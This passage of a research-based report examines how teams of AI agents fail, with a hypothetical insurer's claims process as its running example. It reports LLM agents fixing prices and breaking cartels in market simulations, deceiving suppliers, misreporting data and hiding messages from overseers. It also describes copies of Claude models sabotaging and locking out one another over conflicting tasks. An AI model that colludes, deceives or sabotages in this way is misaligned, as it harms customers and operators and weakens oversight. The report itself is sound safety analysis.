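*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

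In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula, if two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, this would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the checker from the other family accepts 15% instead, shared errors rise to 4.3%, which cancels the gain. The measured difference was similar, with shared errors of 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for mixed pairs. These figures come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from the models' written answers, and with a second type of classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

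A checker's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as its origin. It also helps if the check uses different information, not just a different model. For example, a short program that counted the rows in Sonnet's file would have returned zero. For the same reason, the insurer's comparison of quotes with past repair costs is probably more useful than a second model reading the same quote.

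## Recorded failures of agent teams: what goes wrong, how it spreads and which agent caused it

The search for the missing contact list was one incident. To find out which failures are common, researchers have collected traces from many agent teams and classified what went wrong.

### Fourteen failure modes in three groups

Much of this work builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software packages for running teams of agents). Expert annotators read 150 of the traces and built categories from the failures they found, revising them as they read, a method known as grounded theory. The resulting 14 failure modes form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

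| Group | Failure modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning | 32.3% |
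| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly | 23.5% |

If the insurer's assessment agent guessed what an unclear date meant, for example, that would count as failing to ask for clarification.

To test the definitions, annotators labelled the same traces independently. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

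κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected from chance. If two annotators each mark a failure mode as present in half the traces, they would agree on 50% of traces by chance, so a kappa of 0.88 means they agree on 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 94%. A language model then labelled the whole collection. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, or about 88% agreement in the same example. The shares in the table come from the model's labels. They also depend on the frameworks and tasks that Cemri and colleagues chose, so the insurer could not use them as estimates for its own system.

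The agents in MAST ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect checking differed most between the two. It occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, and the gap was about 40 points or more for the other two models. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because a wrong answer that gets past a check counts as both a failed run and an incorrect check. Step repetition, the most common mode in MAST, occurred in 71% of Gemini's failed runs but also in 59% of its successful ones. An assessor who ranked failure modes by frequency alone would probably spend too much effort on repetition.

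Faulty runs also often finish without any error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a set of tests for agent teams. An insurer that watched only for crashes would miss these failures.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each with an independent 2% chance of error, and any error ruins the result. The chain fails in 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3% of runs, about nine times as often as a single step. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general upper limit for teams whose agents work on separate parts of a task. If errors are independent and any uncorrected error spoils the result, a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent.

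If a check after every step catches and corrects four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chain succeeds in 0.996¹⁰ = 96.1% of runs. A single check at the end would do about as well if it caught and repaired four failed runs in five. But errors would be harder to catch and repair at that point, because a wrong figure may already have passed through several calculations. In the insurer's case, the check would also have to come before the payment.

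These figures assume that a wrong step is equally likely in every run. If a few difficult claims cause errors at every step, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs and the chain succeeds in more than 82% of runs. But the same claims may also mislead the checker. If the checker catches only two errors in five, the chain succeeds in 88.6% of runs instead of 96.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the checker never spoils a correct result. If it wrongly changes 1% of correct results, each step is right with probability 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 98.6%, and the chain succeeds in 87% of runs, which removes most of the benefit. If it spoils more than about 1.6%, the chain succeeds less often than it would without a checker. Tests of a checking agent therefore have to include plenty of correct work.

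Several checks in a row can compensate for the weakness of each. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (2026) describes a system that uses a validation step, a review by a separate agent and escalation to a person to stop errors before publication. If each of *k* checks catches a share *q* of the errors that reach it, a share (1 − *q*)*ᵏ* of all errors gets through. With three checks that each catch four in five, this is 0.8%. That figure again requires the checks to be independent, which is more plausible for a mix of software rules, a model and a person than for three models reading the same file.

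### How the structure of a team affects errors

In a chain, a false statement reaches the agents one after another, and each handoff is a chance to stop it. In a team where all the agents read one another's messages, an agent may read the same false statement several times. If each reading independently has a 20% chance of convincing the agent, five readings have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors this way. In its experiments, an error planted in the first agent's instructions spread through chains step by step.

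In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured how often later agents repair an error and how often they introduce one. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight combinations and answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardised exams. Every agent gave its own answer, so Barrak could compare the answer at each stage with the correct answer.

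Barrak also compared two kinds of handoff. In a simple chain, each agent received the question and the current answer. The structured version gave the agents defined roles and passed their work along in a consistent, validated format. Three Claude agents scored 61% on the programming questions with the simple chain and 98% with the structured version. Most gains on the logic questions were below four points, and a few combinations did slightly worse. The two versions differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which change helped.

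The planner's mistakes were hard for later agents to overcome, and Barrak found that the planner's error rate was the best predictor of the chain's failure. As planner, GPT-4o got 40% of the exam questions wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini. Later agents corrected more answers than they made wrong. Claude as executor corrected a wrong answer in 10% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 0.25%, but as critic the figures were 3% and 1.9%.

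Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector, because it repaired only 1.3% as executor. That figure may understate its ability, because in the eight combinations it never acted as executor after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and so had fewer errors to repair. The chains had little advantage over the best single model, Gemini, which alone scored between 84% and 99% on the three sets of questions. The best chains scored at most about a point higher, at greater cost. Structured handoffs mainly helped weak chains.

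*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team structures on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. The study covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so messages between agents left less for the task.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Error amplification in traces |
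|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Lead agent directing and checking the others | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Peers discussing with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Lead agent plus discussion among peers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the text in the traces, how much extra work coordination errors caused. The 17.2 for independent agents does not mean that they failed 17 times as many tasks. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as many. The third column, calculated from the average completion rates, shows the effect on results. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that error amplification did not significantly predict performance once they accounted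 for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

The type of task mattered more than these averages suggest. Teams with a lead agent completed 63.1% of the financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because several agents could research filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks set in Minecraft, a single agent completed 56.8% and the teams between 17% and 35%, because each action depended on the last and dividing the work only added messages. The study's most robust finding was that teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

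The insurer's claims process looks more like the planning task, since each stage needs the result of the one before. Splitting it among three agents may therefore do little for accuracy. The insurer could still have a good reason to split it, because if the agent that decides what to pay has no access to the bank account, an error in its decision has to pass another agent before money leaves the firm.

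A team's structure may also affect how it fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain that produced a confident probability even though no later stage had checked the evidence. In another case, agents that criticised one another's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view, a form of the false consensus seen in the AI Village. These are individual cases, but they suggest where an assessor might look first.

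### Early warning of a cascade

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, tried to detect trouble before any single message looked wrong. Their software turns each message into numbers that represent its meaning, and estimates how strongly each agent influences the others. It then calculates the curvature of each link in this network:

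κ = 1 − *W* ÷ *d*

In this formula, *d* is the distance between two agents and *W* is the average distance needed to shift one agent's neighbourhood onto the other's. The symbol κ here stands for curvature, not Cohen's kappa. Positive curvature means the two agents draw on much the same sources, as in an echo chamber. Negative curvature marks a bottleneck, where one distorted message can affect a large part of the team. The software learns from normal runs how messages and links usually change together, and raises an alarm when a run departs too far from that pattern.

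Luo and colleagues tested their method on about 2,000 normal runs and 2,000 risky ones, using teams of 12 to 15 agents. Some risky runs involved attacks, and others involved ordinary strains such as limited memory, slow replies and overloaded roles. Given one normal and one risky run, the method ranked the risky one higher 88% of the time for attacks and 83% for ordinary failures. A method that used only the meaning of messages did so 71% and 62% of the time, respectively.

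Warnings came an average of 10.2 rounds ahead in attacks and 3.4 rounds ahead in ordinary failures. The second figure is hard to interpret because Luo and colleagues measure warning time up to the first message that openly breaks a rule, but report that the ordinary failures contained no such messages.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle in practice. The method raised a false alarm 7% of the time on stretches of close but healthy cooperation, chosen because they resemble trouble. If 1% of the insurer's 30,000 claims went wrong, and its detector caught 80% of those and had the same 7% false-alarm rate for whole claims, staff would receive 240 correct alarms and 2,079 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. That might be acceptable if an alarm led to a quick second look, but not if it stopped all payments.

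### Finding the agent and the step

After a failure, the operator needs to know where in the trace it began. MAST labels give the type of failure but not the step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for finding that step. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams, and each failure is labeled with the responsible agent and step.

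The label marks the decisive error in a failed run. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes meet this test, the benchmark labels the earliest.

Suppose the garage network's agent sends a quote without saying that it includes tax. The assessment agent adds the tax again, and the payment agent pays the total. A correction at any of these steps would have prevented the overpayment. The decisive error is the garage network's if the omission counts as a mistake, and the assessment agent's otherwise. The definition is useful for finding a place to intervene and fix the system, but it does not determine how far each party is responsible for the loss.

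Human experts found the labelling hard too. Three of them spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels, then settled those by discussion. They judged what a correction would have changed without rerunning the teams. The definition also makes the optimistic assumption that later agents would have acted correctly after the fix.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could find the same errors. It identified the responsible agent best when it read the whole log at once, averaging 53.5% accuracy. It identified the exact step best when it read one step at a time, but got only 14.2% right. Random guesses would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in one run, and picking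 any of those steps gives the right name.

Long logs were the main difficulty. Logs from the teams assembled by an algorithm had at most ten steps, while those from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, had up to 130. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy at picking the right step fell to almost zero. However, the whole-log method came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time on the Magentic-One logs.

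The three methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried were often wrong about individual runs, but all three correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures overall. An insurer whose agents mishandled a hundred claims could learn which agent to improve first, even if it could not trust the explanation for any one claim.

By 2026, the results were considerably better:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
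|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked directly | 44.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 with DuoTrace | 62.5% | 29.9% |
| CORRECT | 62.5% | 41.9% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% |

These figures come from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a filter called DuoTrace. DuoTrace learns what normal runs look like, selects the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, and passes them with their immediate context to a language model. CORRECT is an earlier method that also relies on a language model. DuoTrace improved all six methods that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried, which suggests that irrelevant text was part of the problem. But the best combination of DuoTrace and another method found the right step in only 31% of the Magentic-One logs.

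A strange-looking step may only be a symptom of an earlier error. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) therefore trace the wrong result back to the information behind it. They then follow the errors forward, noting which ones other agents corrected and which survived, and look separately for loops in which agents keep trying without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. In October 2026 they reported step accuracy 3.45 points above the previous best on the Magentic-One logs and 4.40 points above it on the other logs.

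Some researchers doubt that every failure has a single correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises benchmarks that treat attribution as a rigid labelling task, and proposes one that keeps several expert views of the same failure. *MAESTRO* found that language models acting as judges can disagree about the cause even when given the same material. The range of teams tested is also growing. *BLADE* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark that adds teams that debate and teams that work in a chain.

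For now, an operator can use these tools to decide where to look first, but a person should confirm their findings before anyone changes the system or blames a supplier. The tools also need the whole trace, but the insurer holds only its own part of it.

### Single-agent errors and team failures

A sceptic might argue that few of these failures have much to do with agents working in groups, and that the remedy is ordinary engineering. The largest category in MAST is faults in system design, and many of its failure modes, such as repeating steps or stopping too early, can affect an agent working alone. In line with this view, two redesigns by Cemri and colleagues raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6%.

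The comparison by Kim, Gu and colleagues also supports the objection, because it includes single agents. Those agents contradicted themselves in 12% to 19% of cases and left out needed context in 16% to 25%. Coordination failures, which only teams can have, occurred in 1.8% of cases with a lead agent and 3.2% among peers. The rate reached 12.4% only in the most complicated structure, which combined a lead agent with peers. Most errors in these teams were therefore kinds that single agents also make.

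The structure of the team influenced how many of the agents' errors survived. A lead agent reduced context omissions to 8.3%, while the rate for independent agents stayed at 24.1%. An assessor who knows only how often each agent errs cannot tell these two teams apart. A design fault may also lie in how the agents are arranged rather than in any one agent, which is another reason to check the whole system, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also recommends.

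More capable models will remove some of these failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that such models did better across all the structures. It is less clear how much they will help agents correct one another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, in which its strongest model was the best at bringing out facts that only one agent knew. The tasks were different, and neither result shows what would happen in a claims department.

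The objection is weakest where agents have different owners. MAST came from teams whose agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that directs them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures between agents that keep their information private and act for different principals. Some of these failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as when an agent fails to discover what another can do. For instance, if the insurer's assessment agent never finds out that the garage network's agent can answer questions, it may guess whether a price includes tax instead of asking.

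## Agents that choose alike: identical decisions and price fixing in experiments

Like the trading programs of 2010, agents can cause trouble without any of them making an error. A choice that would be harmless from one agent can do damage when many similar agents make it at once. Similar agents may also collude easily.

### One decision, made many times

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together. In an early version, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that left the subject open, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer,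 which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to one another.

Agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the underlying model. When all three match, agents tend to choose alike even from a huge range of options.

Making identical decisions sharply cut the rewards of Anthropic's agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

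A hypothetical example shows why low variety is dangerous. Suppose the garage network serves 30 insurers and its agent can handle ten disputed quotes an hour. Each insurer's agent disputes a quote in 10% of hours. If the agents decide independently, more than ten disputes arrive in the same hour about once in 11,000 hours, or every 15 months. If they always decide alike, 30 disputes arrive together in one hour out of ten. Both cases average three disputes an hour, and testing any single agent would show the same 10% rate.

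The shared mistakes that weaken majority voting arise in a similar way, but agents can make identical decisions without any of them being wrong. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents can agree on rules may prevent some of these pile-ups, but agents could also use it to agree on prices.

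### The pricing game

Anthropic also had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition. In the textbook version, sellers of the same product each name a price, and buyers choose the cheapest. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit.

Competition should push the price close to the unit cost of 10. Suppose three sellers all charge 15 and buyers want 30 units a round. Each seller sells ten units and makes a profit of 50. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 sells all 30 and makes about 150. The others then have the same reason to undercut it, and this continues until the price is barely above cost.

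If the game repeats, sellers may avoid undercutting because they expect retaliation. Suppose one undercut ends the high price for good. With three sellers, the one that undercuts earns 150 once instead of 50 a round, so undercutting pays only if it expects fewer than three rounds, counting the current one. With eight sellers, each share is only 18.75, and sharing takes eight rounds to match the 150 from one undercut. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows.

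Anthropic's agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Anthropic also counts the second result as collusion. Matching prices alone would not prove it, because sellers with equal costs that compete hard also end up at the same price. The test is how far the price stays above cost, which Anthropic's post does not report. The two cases also differ in law. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes that competition law generally requires an agreement. An investigator can find an agreed price floor in the messages, but matching through a public board leaves no such record.

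### From learning programs to language models

Economists studied this problem before language models could set prices. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple programs compete in a simulated market with two sellers. The programs used Q-learning: they tried different prices, kept a running estimate of what each earned in each situation, and came to favour those with the highest estimates. They settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price.

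Other economists questioned whether this was real coordination. According to Lee's review of the debate, some found that prices can look collusive just because the programs have not explored enough alternatives. But there is evidence from real markets. Where two German petrol stations were each other's only local rivals, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

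*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Agents built on language models do not need this training. In 2024, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and they wrote about concerns over price wars in their plans. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how far prices rose.

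Lee extended this market to four sellers and used the cheapest models from four providers. The agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. The products differed slightly, so a more expensive seller kept some customers. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price, which maximised the sellers' joint profit, was 2.05.

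Lee measured collusion by profit:

Δ = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit under competition (0.0815) and π_M is the profit under monopoly (0.2011). An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. Markets with four Claude agents reached an index of 0.79, or a profit of about 0.176 per seller, more than twice the competitive level. Markets with four Gemini agents reached 0.72, and those with four DeepSeek agents reached 0.24.

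GPT agents gained nothing from collusion by this measure, but customers did not benefit either. The agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly price, and so many buyers left that profits fell. An assessor who tracked only the sellers' profits would have missed the high prices.

### Cartels in a vending-machine simulation

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Besides setting prices, each agent deals with suppliers and can email its rivals. The agents in a game often use models from different companies, so cartels among them do not depend on the agents being identical.

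In an early case, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.8, fixed prices less often. In five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

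In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same tendency, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but this evidently did not stop it from later considering a price-fixing proposal framed as "market stabilization". However, a model that treats its customers as simulated may behave differently with real ones.

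Cartels in the Arena were often unstable. In a game from July 2026, all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). This made it the cheapest seller and reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

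Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but the newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. All three newer models still deceived their suppliers, so testing only for cartels would have made their behaviour look better than it was.

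Training seems to explain part of the variation. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic traced the cartels and other misconduct to two kinds of training, one in running businesses and one in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson's claim that the behaviour then disappeared is too strong, since Andon Labs still found Opus 4.8 in some cartels, but the report suggests that developers can reduce collusion.

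### How much the set-up matters

All these markets are far simpler than real ones, and a few words in the prompt can change the outcome. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well collusion survives when sellers differ. They built agents on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and made them patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

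| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
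| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory. A short-sighted seller has little reason to give up a quick gain, and a seller with poor data cannot reliably detect undercutting. Real competitors usually differ in several such ways, so two identical patient agents are a poor guide to a typical market. But a difference in model size hardly reduced collusion, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

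Having more sellers does not reliably prevent collusion either. In this study, five sellers failed to sustain high prices, but Anthropic reports collusion in experiments with three to eight sellers. The two teams used different models, and some of Anthropic's agents could talk privately.

Lee found no significant difference in collusion between single-model and mixed markets overall. Only markets with one seller per model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion and adding Claude tended to reduce it, while any market with two GPT agents failed to settle. Gemini opened with the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more when they shared a market with it because they priced a few cents lower. An investigator who suspected the most profitable seller could therefore overlook the one that had led prices up.

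Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected GPT-5-mini. In a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarises, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but external enforcement did.

Sceptics are right that the percentages from these experiments do not apply to real markets. But collusion has appeared with several models, prompts and market designs, so an assessor cannot dismiss it as a quirk of one experiment.

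### Fifteen group risks

Huang, Jiang and colleagues used simulations to study fifteen risks, including price fixing, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026). They kept the agents' tasks fixed and varied conditions such as incentives, group composition or signs of authority. Seven of the risks concern agents that exploit incentives or give too much weight to a majority or an authority.

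| Risk | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | 4 of 15 runs |
| Monopolising a resource | Three agents queue for cheap computing time | Two tended to shut out the third when favours were free |
| Avoiding unattractive tasks | Three agents divide up a project | 9 of 18 projects left incomplete |
| Misreporting | One drone passes map data to another | False values in all 8 runs |
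| Exploiting private information | A supplier knows the buyer's maximum price | Supplier took up to 68% of the gains from trade |
| Following a majority | Ten agents help judge a false news story | Wrong verdict in 6 of 10 runs |
| Deferring to authority | Five agents in a chain choose a medical treatment | Wrong in 0 of 10 runs without a cue, 10 of 10 with one |

The other eight risks include following outdated instructions, failing to ask for clarification, duplicating work and hiding messages from overseers. Teams did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. They followed very clear instructions and organised themselves when given very vague ones, but partial instructions hindered their attempts to adapt.

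Most of these samples are too small to estimate how common a behaviour is. Collusion occurred in one of five runs with the basic prompt, in none when the prompt advised long-term thinking, and in three when it also gave the agents a patient personality. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. The misreporting measure counted any false value, so on its own it cannot distinguish deception from error.

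The news experiment also gives weaker evidence of majority pressure than its name suggests. In four of the six runs with a wrong verdict, more agents had judged the story fake than true. The summarising agent still judged it true, perhaps because the story came from well-known outlets and had many views.

The medical experiment has the clearest result. The second agent in the chain gave the correct treatment plan, and the third, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, gave a wrong one. When the prompts for the last two agents stressed the doctor's experience, both agents chose the wrong plan every time, even though the prompts also included a warning that authorities may be wrong. One of the two was the auditor, so a single sentence in a prompt can remove the benefit of having a checker on the team.

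Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these failures on their own. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed when agents benefited from the behaviour and nothing in the environment stopped it. A filter that checks one agent's output has little basis for flagging a price of 15 or a decision to leave a dull task to someone else.

Changing the rules worked better in the computing experiment. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to move each other up until they had used all the cheap time. When each move cost $80, their alliance was only temporary, and fewer runs ended with an agent shut out.

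Instructions can still help. When prompts for the shared project stated that the system would fail unless agents took every step, one project in six failed, compared with three in six under a vaguer appeal to the system's interest. But when two of the three steps had very low payoffs, all three projects failed despite the same warning. The supplier experiment is the most relevant to the insurer, because a garage agent that learned that staff review only payments above 5,000 euros would know something similar to a buyer's maximum price.

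### Testing for behaviour that is not on a list

No list of risks will contain everything a new group of agents might do, but an assessor can run the whole group and measure the results. Operators will mostly have to do this themselves, because developers publish few multi-agent tests in their models' system cards. According to Anderson, the only one is Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests of ability for Opus 5.

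A simple test is to give many copies of an agent the same situation at the same time and count the pairs that make the same choice. In the branch-name case, the 18 matching agents alone form 153 of the 435 possible pairs, or 35%. A high share of matching pairs matters most where the choice uses a limited resource or moves a price. If the share is too high, the operator can stagger the agents' starting times or give them different information, then repeat the test.

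Based on the pricing experiments, the assessor should also vary the number of agents, their models, their time horizons, what they can see of one another and whether they can talk. It is best to change one condition at a time, since the effects can go in either direction. Keppo and colleagues, for example, found higher prices with three sellers than with two or four. The insurer does not know which model the garage network uses, so it should try several in that role. It should also add a second garage agent before it starts buying quotes from two networks.

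Each version needs enough runs to reveal behaviour that occurs only sometimes. A behaviour that occurs in 20% of runs has about a 33% chance of not appearing in five runs (0.8⁵), but only about a 1% chance of not appearing in 20. Even 20 runs have a good chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 50.

The assessor should measure results that matter to the people affected, such as the price customers pay, the share of work completed or how evenly the agents share a resource. Such measures can reveal a problem even if nobody has thought of its cause. The assessor also needs a benchmark for comparison. For the insurer, this could be quotes from garages that still price repairs by hand. If simulated quotes rise month after month while the garages' quotes do not, the insurer has a reason to investigate, even if nobody would call the pattern collusion.

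The agents' written reasoning can help explain such a result, but it is a poor substitute for measuring it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level. Since agents may also behave differently with real customers and money, the insurer should keep tracking the same measures after launch.

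## Three agents, one server: conflict over goals and resources

Agents can do harm by cooperating at other people's expense, as in price fixing, but also by working against one another, even when each is carrying out a legitimate instruction. In another of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave copies of the same model incompatible tasks, and they sabotaged one another's work.

### Four hours of sabotage

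In each run, Anthropic started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's server code, written in Python. One agent had instructions to convert this code to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

The test covered six Claude models: two versions of Mythos (Preview and 5), two of Opus (4.6 and 4.8) and two of Sonnet (4.6 and 5). All of them quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing their work. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own software to protect it.

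Anthropic distinguished four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. In the other runs, the conflict was not settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each*, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 settled about 60% of their runs by force. They left dozens of others unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most of their runs within two hours. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on Anthropic's charts.

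In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes attached to their code, removed what they had planted, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

### How the conflict escalates

Suppose the Rust agent installs its version of the program, and the Go agent notices the change and replaces it with its own version. When the Rust agent sees that its work is gone, it could conclude that somebody else has a different job to do on the same machine, or that somebody is attacking it. The models tended to assume an attack and took steps to protect their work, which looked like an attack to the other agents. After a few rounds, each agent's belief that it was under attack had become true, because the others really were sabotaging its work. Watching them more closely would only have confirmed that belief.

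Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Runs tended to end well when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. But this insight may not be enough, because an agent that means the others no harm can still see a reason to lock them out before the conflict gets worse. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent reasoned that cutting off the others could harm "real colleagues", then weighed this against "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable".

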